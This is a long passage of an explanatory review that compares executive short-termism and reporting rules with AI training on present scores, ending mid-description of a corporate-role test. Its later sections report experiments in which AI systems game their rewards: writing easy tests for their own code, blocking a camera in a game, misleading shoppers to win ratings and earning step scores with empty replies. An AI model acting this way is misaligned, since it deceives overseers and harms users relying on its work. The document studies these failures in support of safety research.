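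The share-price result is the most convincing, because the gains in profit and sales are only borderline significant and the early dip could easily be chance. The votes were not binding, and although long-term pay rose substantially afterwards, some boards may have ignored the vote. If so, changing the pay itself would have a bigger effect than the study measured.

It is less clear that the longer wait caused the improvement. Many of these proposals also asked for more pay in shares, and Jensen would have expected a bigger stake in the company to help by itself. Investors may also have welcomed the sign that shareholders could overrule the board. The companies had more than seven times the assets of other listed companies, and Flammer and Bansal caution against applying the results to companies without activist shareholders. Still, these votes and the cuts in investment before shares vest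 are reasonable evidence that longer vesting would help at large companies where executives can sell early.

### How often companies report

A report that covers a short period can make a good investment look bad. Suppose a product launch costs $8 million in the spring and brings in $10 million in the summer. A report covering both seasons shows a gain of $2 million, while quarterly reports first show a loss of $8 million. A manager who worries about the share price in July may decide not to launch. Paul Polman, who ran the consumer goods company Unilever, stopped its quarterly reports in 2009. He said its managers no longer discussed postponing a launch by a month or two to meet quarterly commitments.

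Frequent reports also have benefits. They help investors spot waste, and they can make it cheaper for a company to raise money. We can't tell from theory alone whether these benefits outweigh the drawbacks.

*Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam, 2017) studies the period when American companies began to report more often. The SEC required yearly reports from 1934, half-yearly reports from 1955 and quarterly reports from 1970. Most companies on the New York Stock Exchange were already reporting quarterly by the mid-1950s, and the smaller American Stock Exchange began pressing its companies to do so in 1962. Kraft and colleagues could therefore compare 545 cases in which a company had to report more often with similar companies that already reported quarterly.

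Investment in buildings and equipment fell by 1.5 to 1.9 percent of total assets at the companies that had to change, relative to the others, and stayed lower for at least five years. Their productivity and sales growth also declined, whereas cutting only waste should have made them more productive. The cuts came mainly in industries where investment takes longer to raise earnings, and the companies did not cut short-lived assets such as inventories.

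This is good evidence of short-termism, because one outside event is unlikely to have coincided with three separate rule changes. But the evidence is old. Kraft and colleagues suggest the effect may be larger today because managers now care more about the share price, but it could equally be smaller because investors can now learn about a company from many sources besides its reports. The study also lacked usable data on research spending.

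*Consequences of More Frequent Reporting* (Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal, 2021) found that requiring British companies to report more often had virtually no effect on their investment, and neither did ending the requirement. More analysts followed the companies while the requirement applied, and companies that went back to half-yearly reports after 2014 lost some of that coverage.

The British rule was much weaker than the American one, which may explain the difference. It came from a European directive that required companies only to describe their business between half-yearly reports. Kraft and colleagues note that 94 percent of the British companies that began issuing these descriptions because of the rule gave no quarterly sales or earnings figures. A company that doesn't report quarterly earnings has no quarterly target to miss. Yet Ernstberger and colleagues studied the same directive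 and found that companies more often adjusted real business decisions to reach quarterly targets. Both results could be true if companies mostly shifted spending by a few weeks.

Singapore required full quarterly accounts from 2003, but only from companies worth more than S$75 million. *The effect of mandatory quarterly reporting on firm value* (Kajüter, Klassmann and Nienhaus, 2019) compared companies just above and just below this threshold and found that the requirement reduced a company's value by 5 percent. Extra costs could explain this reduction without any lost investment. At a discount rate of 10 percent, an extra cost of S$375,000 a year would lower the value of a S$75 million company by S$3.75 million, or 5 percent. From February 2020, Singapore's exchange required quarterly reports only from companies it considered riskier, according to the law firm Allen & Gledhill (2020).

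The opposite happened when Germany reduced what quarterly reports had to contain. *The Deregulation of Quarterly Reporting and Its Effects on Information Asymmetry* found that investors became less equally informed and that companies lost value on average, with a stronger effect for leading shares. Perhaps quarterly reports are a burden for small companies but worth their cost for large ones, which can spread the expense over a bigger business and have more investors who use the figures.

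### The SEC's 2026 proposal

On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed to let American listed companies report every six months. A company could file one half-yearly report, on a new Form 10-S, in place of the three quarterly reports it now files between annual reports. It would choose each year by ticking a box on the cover of its annual report, according to the law firm Orrick's *SEC proposes elective semiannual reporting option for public companies* (2026). *SEC Releases Proposed Semiannual Reporting Rule* (2026), from the law firm Fenwick, explains that the new form would require the same information as a quarterly report, but for six months. Companies would have 40 or 45 days after the half-year ends to file it.

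The SEC's web page *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), last updated on 31 July, listed the rule as proposed and mentioned a large number of comments. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) still called it a proposal on 24 November.

The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, argues that companies and their investors should decide how often a company reports. In a statement carried by Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*, he said the "rigidity" of the current rules prevents this.

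Several groups that represent financial professionals object to less frequent reports. Almazora (2026), in *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, reports that the Investment Adviser Association, the CFP Board and the CFA Institute expect wider information gaps and higher costs for advisers and their clients. The article from the Wharton business school, which features four accounting professors, argues that the SEC overstates the benefits and understates the harms. Persson (2026), in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*, warns that more choice could make reporting less standardised.

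Most investors want to keep quarterly reports, according to a survey described in *Investors oppose semiannual reporting, says poll* (Cohn, 2026). Keep It Quarterly, a campaign against the rule, reports more than 200,000 comments, 99 percent of them opposed, in *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026). People who write to a regulator, often at a campaign's request, are not a representative sample. Investors' opposition also doesn't show that quarterly reports are good for investment, because investors can want more information about a company even if its managers would make better decisions when they disclosed less.

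If companies did switch, the American study would be a better guide than the British one, because the proposal would remove full quarterly accounts. But many might not switch. Companies with good results would want to keep reporting them, as in Edmans, Heinle and Huang's model. A company that stopped could also lose analyst coverage, as British companies did. The switch might then appeal mostly to small companies that want to save money and to managers with something to hide, while large companies under pressure to meet quarterly targets kept reporting every quarter.

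## Carrying the argument over to AI training

A board that pays an executive in shares rewards behaviour before its results are known, and so does a developer who trains an AI system on a present score. The board corresponds to the developer, the executive to the AI system, and the share price to the score.

| Company | AI training |
|---|---|
| Share price | The overseer's estimate of how well a plan will turn out |
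| Reported earnings | Visible signs of quality, such as passed tests or a clear explanation |
| Hidden investment, such as client service | Quality the overseer can't see, such as how easy a program will be to repair |
| The date on which the executive sells her shares | The end of the period over which training credits an action with later results |

The developer chooses how long the period in the last row lasts. In *one-step training*, this period is as short as possible, because training reinforces each action only by its own immediate score. This is like an executive selling all her shares on the day she makes a decision.

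### Paying for changes in the score

A system learns slowly if its only reward comes at the end of a long task, so developers often add small rewards for progress. These can have unintended effects. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recalls an AI system that was learning to ride a bicycle to a goal. It was rewarded for moving towards the goal and not penalised for moving away, so it rode in circles.

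Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of payment that avoids this. Give every situation s a score Φ(s). When the system moves from s to s′, pay it

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ, the discount factor, is the number (at most one) by which training multiplies a reward for each step of delay. If γ is 1, riding away from the goal now costs as much as riding towards it earns.

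Suppose γ is 1 and the score goes from 80 to 90, then to 85, then to 100. The payments are 10, −5 and 15. They add up to 20, which is the final score minus the first. The scores in between cancel because each enters the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. With discounting, the payments over N steps add up to

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The first score, Φ(s₀), is the same whatever the system does, so it can't affect which behaviour earns the most, but the final score can. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in a task that never ends, discounting shrinks the final score to zero. In a task that does end, the developer has to set it to zero. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example of what happens otherwise. A system can finish in one of two places. The first brings no real reward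 but has a score of 1,000, and the second brings a real reward of 100 but has a score of 10. Unless γ is below about 0.1, the system chooses the first.

When the final score is zero, the added rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from simple rescaling of the original reward, no other kind of added reward for moving between situations can guarantee this in every environment.

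Suppose a project has a score of 80 and the system can choose between two plans. Plan A looks worth 100 and will yield 100. Plan B looks worth 120 but will yield only 60.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in score when the overseer sees the plan | +20 | +40 |
| Real yield | +100 | +60 |
| Change in score when the project ends and the score goes to zero | −100 | −120 |
| Total | +20 | −20 |

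The system picks plan B if the developer rewards only the first change in score, and plan A if the developer rewards all three changes. The overseer's mistake about plan B raises the first change and lowers the third by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the total.

A shareholder earns the same three amounts, as dividends and changes in the share price. If she sells early, she keeps the gain from an inflated price, but if she holds her shares until the company has paid out everything, she gets only the dividends. This supports long vesting. Long vesting has the same drawback in AI training, because the developer has to wait for the real yield, and a present score was supposed to avoid that wait.

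Cutting a task off early brings the problem back. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), a system learning to navigate keeps its last score if it runs out of time, much as an executive keeps the price at which she sold. The paper's formulas also imply that rewarding changes in score doesn't suit one-step training. Suppose the system starts 20 steps from its goal and its score is minus the fraction of the distance that remains. A step forward earns a reward of about 0.05, while dying earns 1 because it ends the task and moves the score from −1 to zero. Over the whole task, these rewards add up to the same amount whether the system dies or reaches the goal, so only the real reward separates the two outcomes. One-step training never adds them up, so it would teach the system to die unless the penalty for dying was greater than the reward for the change in score.

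### When the overseer is right on average

The main lesson of Stein's model for AI training is that an overseer whose scores are right on average can still encourage waste if the system does things the overseer can't see.

Suppose a system writes programs and the overseer watches a demonstration of each one. A program that does a point better in its demonstration is usually worth $10 more, because the system understood the task better. But the system can gain a point by spending an hour polishing the demonstration instead of making the program easy to repair, which makes the program worth $4 less. If it always polishes for five hours, the overseer learns to subtract $50 from each score for the polish and $20 for the costlier repairs, and the scores are right on average. If the system then doesn't polish one demonstration, that program's score falls by $50, although the program is worth $20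 more.

Bond, Edmans and Goldstein (2012), in *The Real Effects of Financial Markets*, explain this by distinguishing how well a price forecasts a company's value from how well it reveals the information people need to make good decisions. To give a manager the right incentives, the price has to reflect what he did. The prices in Stein's model forecast value well but contain no information about the manager's hidden actions.

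Unlike Stein's manager, who wants money, an AI system may not want anything. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) argues that performance pay relies on self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack, and that giving them self-interest could make matters worse. He adds that the problem with AI agents is often a lack of competence, as when a customer-service agent misstates a company's policy because the situation is unfamiliar.

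These are good reasons not to offer an AI system a bonus, but they matter less for training, which changes the system itself. Some of the system's attempts will happen to be more polished than others. Those attempts score higher, so training makes polishing more common, whether or not the system wants a high score or knows that an overseer exists. This happens only if the system sometimes tries polishing and training lasts long enough for the difference in scores to matter. Stein's manager finds his best choice immediately, whereas training takes time, so a trained system may waste less than the model predicts.

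A system might also write programs that are hard to repair because it lacks the skill to write better ones, and this could look the same from outside. To tell the two causes apart, a developer could train one copy with an overseer who inspects the code and another with an overseer who only watches demonstrations. If only the first copy learned to write programs that are easy to repair, the second copy's failure would be due to how it was scored.

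Retraining the overseer on real outcomes doesn't remove the waste by itself, since the overseer in the example has already learned to subtract the right amounts. But retraining does prevent a worse problem. An overseer that is never updated keeps adding $10 for every point, so the scores rise while the programs get worse. This is a form of *reward hacking*, which is earning a high score through behaviour the score's designer would not want. It resembles WorldCom more than Stein's model, because the inflated figures do mislead.

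Retraining could also reduce the waste if it taught the overseer to recognise code that is hard to repair, since the system's choice would no longer be hidden. Or the overseer might learn to give demonstrations less weight because some versions of the system polish much more than others. This second remedy is weaker because, if the score is the system's only reward, the system still gains from polishing at $2 a point. Both remedies depend on outcomes, which for two-year projects are not known until two years later, when the developer may already be training a different system.

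### What the manager added, and what others will fix

Even when investors can see a manager's work, the share price may reward the wrong part of it. Bresnahan, Milgrom and Paul (1992) point out in *The Real Output of the Stock Exchange* that shareholders want the price to reflect what the manager added, whereas traders want to know what the whole company is worth. Traders may therefore study the next earnings report more closely than the research laboratory, even if the manager's effort does more good in the laboratory.

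In *On the Efficiency of Stock-Based Compensation*, Paul (1992) considered a case where investors can observe the profitability of every project equally well. He found that the manager's pay gives the most weight to the projects whose profits are the poorest guide to the manager's effort, and that this weight doesn't depend on how productive the effort is in those projects.

For example, suppose a company owns a mine, whose profit depends mostly on metal prices, and a steadier repair business. Profit typically varies by $30 million at the mine and $10 million at the repair business, and investors' information about each is typically off by $10 million. Investors should therefore give news about the mine a weight of 0.9, which is 30² divided by (30² + 10²), and news about the repair business a weight of 0.5. A month of the manager's time would add $1 million to the mine's profit or $1.5 million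 to the repair business's. The company's market value would rise by $900,000 if he spent the month at the mine and $750,000 if he spent it at the repair business, so he chooses the mine.

An overseer that predicts outcomes well could have the same effect. It would react strongly to signs that customers want a product and weakly to careful work on a routine part of it. Unlike shareholders, developers can reduce this problem by having the system attempt the same task many times and comparing the attempts. This removes the luck of getting an easy task, but it doesn't uncover hidden quality. Paul also found that investors have the greatest incentive to collect information about the projects that are the poorest guide to effort. AI training need not have this problem, because the developer decides what the overseer studies.

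A manager who wants a high share price may also ignore what he knows. Bond and colleagues cite a model by Brandenburger and Polak in which such managers do what investors already believe is best, even when they have better information. Similarly, an AI system that knew more than its overseer would score well by proposing the plan the overseer already favoured.

Prices can also hide a problem because investors expect somebody to fix it. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) gives the example of a board that uses the share price to decide whether to replace the chief executive. Suppose a share is worth $80 under a passable executive and $60 under a bad one, and replacing the bad one would raise it to $80. If investors know that the executive is bad and expect the board to replace him, they will pay $80, so the board can't tell from the price that it needs to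 act. But if investors expect the board to do nothing, they will pay only $60, and the board could then tell from the price that it should replace him.

The investors in this model know the company's prospects perfectly, so better forecasts wouldn't help. Bond and colleagues found that the board can still make the right decision if it has fairly precise information of its own. With less precise information it may intervene too often or too rarely, and with very poor information it can't carry out the policy it wants.

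A developer could run into this problem when using an overseer's scores to choose which plans people should review. If reviewers usually repair dangerous flaws, an overseer who predicts final results may score a flawed plan as highly as a passable one. The developer could instead ask the overseer what the plan would be worth if nobody repaired it, and how likely it is to need repair. Bond and colleagues propose a similar remedy for markets, a security that pays out if the board or regulator intervenes. *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices* (Bond and Goldstein, 2015) found that a government sometimes does best to commit to relying less on market prices, because relying on them can make them less informative.

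### Scoring predicted consequences

One-step training seems to remove a system's reason to scheme for higher scores later, because later scores don't count. In 2020 the AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah debated how much this helps when the overseer scores each action by its predicted consequences.

Ngo argued that training an AI on judgements of each action makes the overseer's job much harder. To train a program to play Go this way, the overseer would have to judge how much each move helps, whereas in ordinary training it only has to recognise who won. Similarly, an email is easier to judge once the reply has arrived.

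He also argued that one-step training can reward the same long-term plans as ordinary training. Let M(s, a) be the overseer's score for taking action a in situation s. A system that looks ahead will choose the same actions if its reward is

R = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

which is the present score minus the discounted value of the best score available at the next step. As with the payments for progress, the scores in between cancel. What remains is the score of the first action, so the system does best by choosing the action with the highest M.

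Ngo also did not think that one-step training would prevent manipulation. He imagined a system that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda in favour of AI. To score the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book. The predicted propaganda influences the overseer, who gives the first paragraph a slightly higher score. Ngo argued that if the overseer's predictions were too vague to include the propaganda, they would probably also be too vague to train a system that builds rockets, because the overseer would have to know months ahead which bolts the rocket will need.

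Shah agreed that one-step training doesn't make a system think only about the short term. He defended it because he thought mistakes would do less harm. A small mistake in a reward for results can make a catastrophic plan score highest, but a small mistake in approving individual actions probably won't. He gave the example of an AI system that circled in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race, and said that a person who had to approve each action would not have approved the circling. Ngo replied that a person who notices bad behaviour can penalise it just as well in ordinary training.

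Shah and Ngo came to agree that they mainly differed over whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought that an overseer more capable than the system, perhaps with help from other AI systems, could often do so. Ngo expected that approval good enough to train a highly capable system would amount to predicting consequences.

The evidence from companies partly supports Ngo. A share price is a score for predicted consequences, and executives find ways to raise the current price. One-step training would similarly give a system reason to make its current plan look good. But it would remove the incentive for tricks that help only by raising a later score. An executive who talks analysts' forecasts down this month gains when the company beats them next month. Under one-step training, a system would gain nothing from such a move unless the overseer foresaw the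 result and approved of it.

Ngo also considered a compromise in which the overseer waits to see what happens and then scores each action separately. Like a longer vesting period, the delay gives the overseer more evidence. It also gives the system more time to influence what the overseer sees, much as Benmelech's executives can use a long vesting period to keep hiding a slowdown.

### A model in which prices restrain AI systems

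Share prices cause the waste in Stein's model, but other prices might reduce it. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models companies that hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent diverts an amount b to a task its owner doesn't want, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The agent values the company's profit as well as its score on the unwanted task. In the main version of the model, it diverts capacity until

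mΠₐ = ψ/(b₀ + b).

Here Πₐ is the profit from one more unit of useful capacity, and m is the fraction of profit that owners expect to keep after allowing for a possible disaster. The constants ψ and b₀ describe how much the agent gains from the unwanted task.

When ψ is 10, b₀ is 1, m is 1 and Πₐ is 2, the agent diverts 4 units. If all agents divert capacity, companies want fewer workers, so wages fall and the remaining useful capacity becomes more profitable. If that raises Πₐ to 2.5, each agent diverts only 3 units. But diversion also makes the disaster more likely, and if this lowers m to 0.8, each agent diverts 4 units again.

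Because the two effects oppose each other, the economy can settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. Checking the agents more closely doesn't always help, since the extra useful work raises wages and makes useful work less profitable. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible figures, and their central estimates implied little diversion. This is very weak evidence about real systems, and Pinter calls the exercise exploratory. Falling wages also restrain diversion only if the agent cares about profit. They would give a system trained only on an overseer's score no reason to divert less.

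### Where the analogy is weak

Traders make money by correcting a share price, but nobody profits from correcting an overseer's score unless the developer pays for corrections. The overseer may also be a single AI model trained on much the same material as the system it scores, so it may share that system's blind spots. Stein's model is therefore a favourable case for a developer, because the share price in it is right on average and an overseer's score may not be.

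A developer could set up a market in which traders bet on whether a plan will succeed, but such markets tend to work badly for distant events. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, describes a contract that costs 50 cents and pays $1 if an event happens, when the true chance is 60 percent. A buyer expects to gain 10 cents whether the outcome is known tomorrow or in five years. Over five years she might earn 50 percent or more by investing the money elsewhere, so she has little reason to buy the contract and help correct its price. Page and Clemen studied 1,787 such markets and found that prices were fairly accurate shortly before an event but too close to 50 percent long before it.

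Shares largely avoid this problem because they earn a return while the investor waits. Paying interest on bets may help in the same way. Maresca used language models as simulated traders and found that moving an event from four days to two years away biased prices by 0.72 percentage points. Paying interest removed about 83 percent of the resulting loss of accuracy. But Page and Clemen found biases of 4.7 to 10.9 points among real traders, so the simulation may understate the problem.

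The developer's task is easier than a board's in some ways. A company has to pay an executive more if it makes her wait longer and bear more risk. A developer can credit an AI system's actions with results over a longer period without compensating the system, although luck over that period makes learning slower. The developer can also keep a full record of what the system did, which investors can't do with an executive. However, Kolt warns that monitoring may not work well for AI agents that act very fast and make decisions people can't interpret.

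Other differences make the problem harder in AI training. Executives worry about their reputations and about prison, but a system in training faces nothing similar unless the developer builds it into the reward. Economists' models also usually assume that whoever delegates a task knows everything the agent could do, even if they can't see what it actually does. The investors in Stein's model, for example, can allow for cuts in client service because they know managers make them. But a system that makes millions of attempts in training may well find a trick that nobody has thought of, which an overseer can't allow for.

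## Experiments on AI systems trained or judged on a present score

AI developers can train the same system twice and change only how they score it, whereas economists can't run the same company twice with different pay contracts. Developers can also check the result against a measure of real quality that they left out of the score. Most experiments so far use small models and artificial tasks, but some directly test the predictions about one-step training.

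### One-step training with an estimate of the future

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a form of one-step training at Google DeepMind. Ordinary training also counts later rewards, but MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", credits an action only with

rᴵ + rᴬ,

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. Shah, who had defended one-step training in his exchange with Ngo, was one of the researchers.

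The method is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which a system earns a high score through two or more steps that only work together. An executive does something similar when she talks analysts' forecasts down and then beats them. In the main experiment, a language model had the same opportunity because it wrote the tests its own work had to pass.

The model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models. It first read a programming problem and wrote ten tests, each with an input and an expected output. A fixed copy of the same model rated every test from 0 to 1 for whether the input was valid and the output correct, but not for whether the tests covered the difficult cases. The model then wrote a program, and its reward was the fraction of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for long code. The reward for the tests counted a tenth as much as the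 reward for the program. To measure real quality, the researchers held back ten to twenty reliable tests for each problem.

Suppose the model's program would pass 60 percent of a thorough set of tests and all of an easy set. The tests in both sets are correct, so either set earns the full 0.1 reward for the test-writing step. Under ordinary training, the total reward is 0.7 with the thorough tests and 1.1 with the easy ones, so the model learns to write easy tests. Under MONA, the reward for the test-writing step is 0.1 whichever set the model writes.

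Farquhar and colleagues ran the experiment ten times with each method, using the same rewards. After ordinary training, the model earned high rewards by writing easy tests, and its programs did badly on the held-back tests. The model trained with MONA earned lower rewards but wrote better programs. Models tried easy tests under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced the habit. A second two-step experiment, in which a model had to ignore applicants' nationality when deciding on loans, gave a similar result.

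This is good evidence that one-step training removes the reason to prepare an easy target. It is less informative about the other half of the method, because the rating of the tests was hardly an estimate of future usefulness. The researchers also told the model to act as a bad programmer, so that training would have something to improve, and they believe this affected what it tried.

### Longer horizons and less accurate estimates

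A simple computer game tested the overseer's estimates more directly. The player's task is to push one of two boxes into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. The player earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 points per move. It can therefore score almost twice as much by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole.

Farquhar and colleagues computed the best strategy for players that counted rewards over different numbers of moves. For the overseer's estimate, they used the value of each position to a player that behaves as intended, and then added random errors. With an accurate estimate, a player that counted only the next move pushed in one box and stopped. Players that looked further ahead were more likely to block the camera. When the errors were large, the most short-sighted players failed at the task, and doing well required looking further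 ahead. Even then, some players looked far enough ahead to solve the task but not far enough to block the camera. The researchers could find the right number of moves because they knew what the intended behavior looked like, which a developer often won't know.

Longer vesting is supposed to make executives behave better, but a longer horizon made these players behave worse, because they could make the later score less accurate by blocking the camera. Lengthening the period therefore helps only if the system can't corrupt the later score.

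Farquhar and colleagues also proved that one-step training finds the best strategy if the overseer's estimates equal the future rewards the best strategy would earn. If the estimates equal what an expert would earn by taking over after the current step, the trained system does at least as well as the expert. It can do better because it chooses the best action at each step, which the expert may not do.

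### Pleasing the overseer, and losing good plans

MONA doesn't stop a system from pleasing the overseer within a single step. In a formal analysis, Farquhar and colleagues found that MONA removes the system's incentive to influence later situations and rewards, but not its incentive to influence the overseer's estimate of the current action. A chatbot can still agree with a user's mistaken belief to get a better rating. In the programming task, the model could write a program that just stores the expected test answers. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such tricks are usually easier to detect than multi-step ones, provided the developer keeps each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

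The method can also reduce performance, because the system won't learn a good plan if the overseer can't see why it is good. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. An overseer who scored moves by how useful they looked would probably have discouraged it. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues meant MONA for systems whose harmful tricks people can't detect. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because developers could probably still notice and correct those systems' tricks.

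A developer could avoid losing some good plans by consulting a better forecaster than the overseer, such as a prediction market. But traders who expect a trick to score well have reason to bet on it and none to reveal that it is a trick. The overseer might then reward the trick without understanding it.

AI traders might make such a market cheap to run. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had copies of a language model trade a share that was always worth 14 units in *LLM Trading*. With the two most accurate models, the average squared gap between price and value was below 1, compared with about 430 for the average price in markets with human traders. However, the models could calculate the share's value from their instructions, which nobody can do for a two-year engineering project.

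### Judges who see the consequences first

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied how a chatbot can mislead its judge within a single conversation. Developers often train chatbots on ratings from people, or from a model that stands in for people. A judge who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the chatbot's own words influence that prediction. Liang and colleagues therefore simulated the consequences of the advice and showed them to the judge before asking for a rating, a method they call hindsight simulation.

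In their main task, a chatbot advised a customer who was choosing between three products. Only the chatbot could see each product's features. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, decided what to buy and judged which of two shops' chatbots had given better service. In one version it judged immediately after the conversations. In the other it first learned whether the product it had bought met its main requirement. The researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons for training.

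They measured the real benefit to the customer separately. A customer who buys nothing scores 0, and one who buys a product without the required feature scores −1. Otherwise the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If two televisions have the required resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

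Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a small open model, once with immediate ratings and once with hindsight. With immediate ratings, the customer's satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the average benefit was −0.71. Since no purchase can score below −1, at least 71 percent of customers must have bought a product that lacked what they needed. With hindsight, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but the average benefit rose to 0.18. Immediate ratings also led to worse advice in tests on restaurants and online courses.

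Hindsight helped even when the small chatbot's own model simulated the consequences, but the benefit in that case was only 0.12. Liang and colleagues explain that although a poor simulator makes mistakes, the chatbot can't influence them by what it tells the customer.

They then tested two trained versions of a newer model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people in ten shopping scenarios.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
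|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the consequences (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots until they learned what they had bought, so their immediate ratings were nearly useless for telling good advice from bad. The study had 200 participants, but it is less precise than you might expect from that number because it covered only ten scenarios and people read prepared replies. The purchases were also imaginary, and people spending their own money might have checked the chatbots' claims more carefully.

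Training with hindsight corrects only the errors that the judge learns about. In one case, a chatbot trained this way told a customer that a $950 dishwasher was the only one with adjustable racks, although a $770 machine had them too. The customer would have found that the $950 machine met the requirement and been satisfied, without learning about the cheaper one. A cut in client service stays hidden in much the same way in Stein's model.

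### Foresight or hindsight

The two papers recommend nearly opposite remedies. Liang and colleagues don't want judges to have to predict, because a chatbot can gain by making their predictions too hopeful. Farquhar and colleagues want overseers to predict and to ignore what actually happened. They regard a misleading answer as a single-step problem, which developers should tackle by other means, such as helping the overseer to judge better. They object to the hindsight method because it rewards a system for anything that makes the later evidence look good, including manipulation spread over several steps. In their experiments, multi-step reward hacking returned when they computed the overseer's score from outcomes, even though they still used one-step training.

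These results are consistent with each other. In the shopping task, nothing the chatbot said could change whether a television had the required resolution, and the chatbot could not act after the sale. Evidence from after the sale was therefore safe to use. In the programming and camera tasks, the system's early actions affected the later evidence.

Farquhar and colleagues point out that training a system on simulated consequences gives it no reason to exploit features of the real world that the simulator leaves out. But they consider this less safe than having the overseer predict the consequences, because the system may still find a trick that works in the simulator. A task in which a system could both mislead the judge now and tamper with the evidence later would be a better test of which danger matters more.

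### Scores for partial solutions

Scoring a long mathematical solution before it is finished is a small-scale example of the present-score problem, because nobody knows from the first few lines whether the solution will reach the right answer. Developers sometimes score each step with a *step-by-step reward model*, or process reward model. Some of these models estimate the chance that the solution will succeed, so their scores are value estimates. Others score only whether each step is correct.

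*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained several open language models on about 8,000 problems, using a reward model that had learned from people's labels of correct and incorrect steps. The usual method credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones. Suppose a solution begins with three planning steps that score 0.9 each and then makes an error that scores −0.8. The first planning step gets credit for 1.9, so training makes it more common although the solution is wrong. Under this method, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to plan without solving anything. Its training collapsed at the 25th update, and its average on five sets of mathematics problems fell from 39.5 percent before training to about 30 percent by the 80th update.

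Cheng and colleagues then credited each step with the lowest score from that point on. In the example, all four steps get −0.8, so training makes all of them less common. This kept training stable for much longer, and the average rose to 49.3 percent. But a solution that stops after the planning still gets 0.9, so the model can get a higher score by leaving out the hard part. By the 270th update, the scores were rising while the number of correct answers fell sharply. The model had started to reply with irrelevant phrases such as "Thank you", or with nothing. The reward model gave these replies high scores because it scored each step without any information about whether more would follow.

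In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found inflated scores with a reward model that does estimate the chance of success. They trained a small language model on problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, and rewarded it according to the score the reward model gave its last step. The average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8. If the scores had been accurate, the language model would have solved over 80 percent of the problems, but it never solved more than 3 to 4 percent.

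To find out what had raised the scores, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the model before training. Style accounted for about 43 percent of the increase. The rest remained after rewording, but the model's low accuracy in training suggests that little of it was due to sound mathematics. Rewording ordinary solutions had barely changed the scores from a larger reward model in the same family. Checking a reward model on ordinary work may therefore miss weaknesses that training later exploits.

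Rewarding real results as well can help. When Cheng and colleagues also rewarded correct final answers on a tenth of the problems, training stayed stable and the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 53.3 percent, compared with 48.3 percent when they rewarded only correct final answers, on all the problems. But this doesn't always work. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), training with one step-by-step reward model ended in reward hacking for every language model considered, even when correct answers also earned a reward.

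Another approach is to use step scores only early in training. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes an AI agent that learned to edit videos. When the reward for good steps stayed constant, the agent's step scores kept rising after the 30th update while its finished work got worse. Late in training, it often kept gathering evidence and never committed to a result. Phasing out the step reward between the 20th and 30th updates, and rewarding only the final result after that, reduced the problem.

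A developer who trains a system on two-year projects would have the inflated scores but no ready way to correct them. One-step training alone probably wouldn't help in these cases, because a planning step or an empty reply earns its high score immediately. The overseer would also have to recognise that such a step doesn't bring the solution any closer.

### Language models in corporate roles

Researchers have also given language models jobs like those of the executives in the finance studies. These experiments test how a model behaves when a prompt describes a role and a goal. They don't train the model on a share price or any other score, so they can't show what such training would teach it.

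*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested eight models in the role of financial assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. Each model reviewed documents containing an ambiguous warning sign. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that the total was still below a reporting threshold. Some prompts added that the assistant's main objective was to maximise profitability, and that it should neither escalate routine matters nor miss serious risks. Each model was given each combination of three documents and three prompt versions 50 times, for a total of 3,600 trials.

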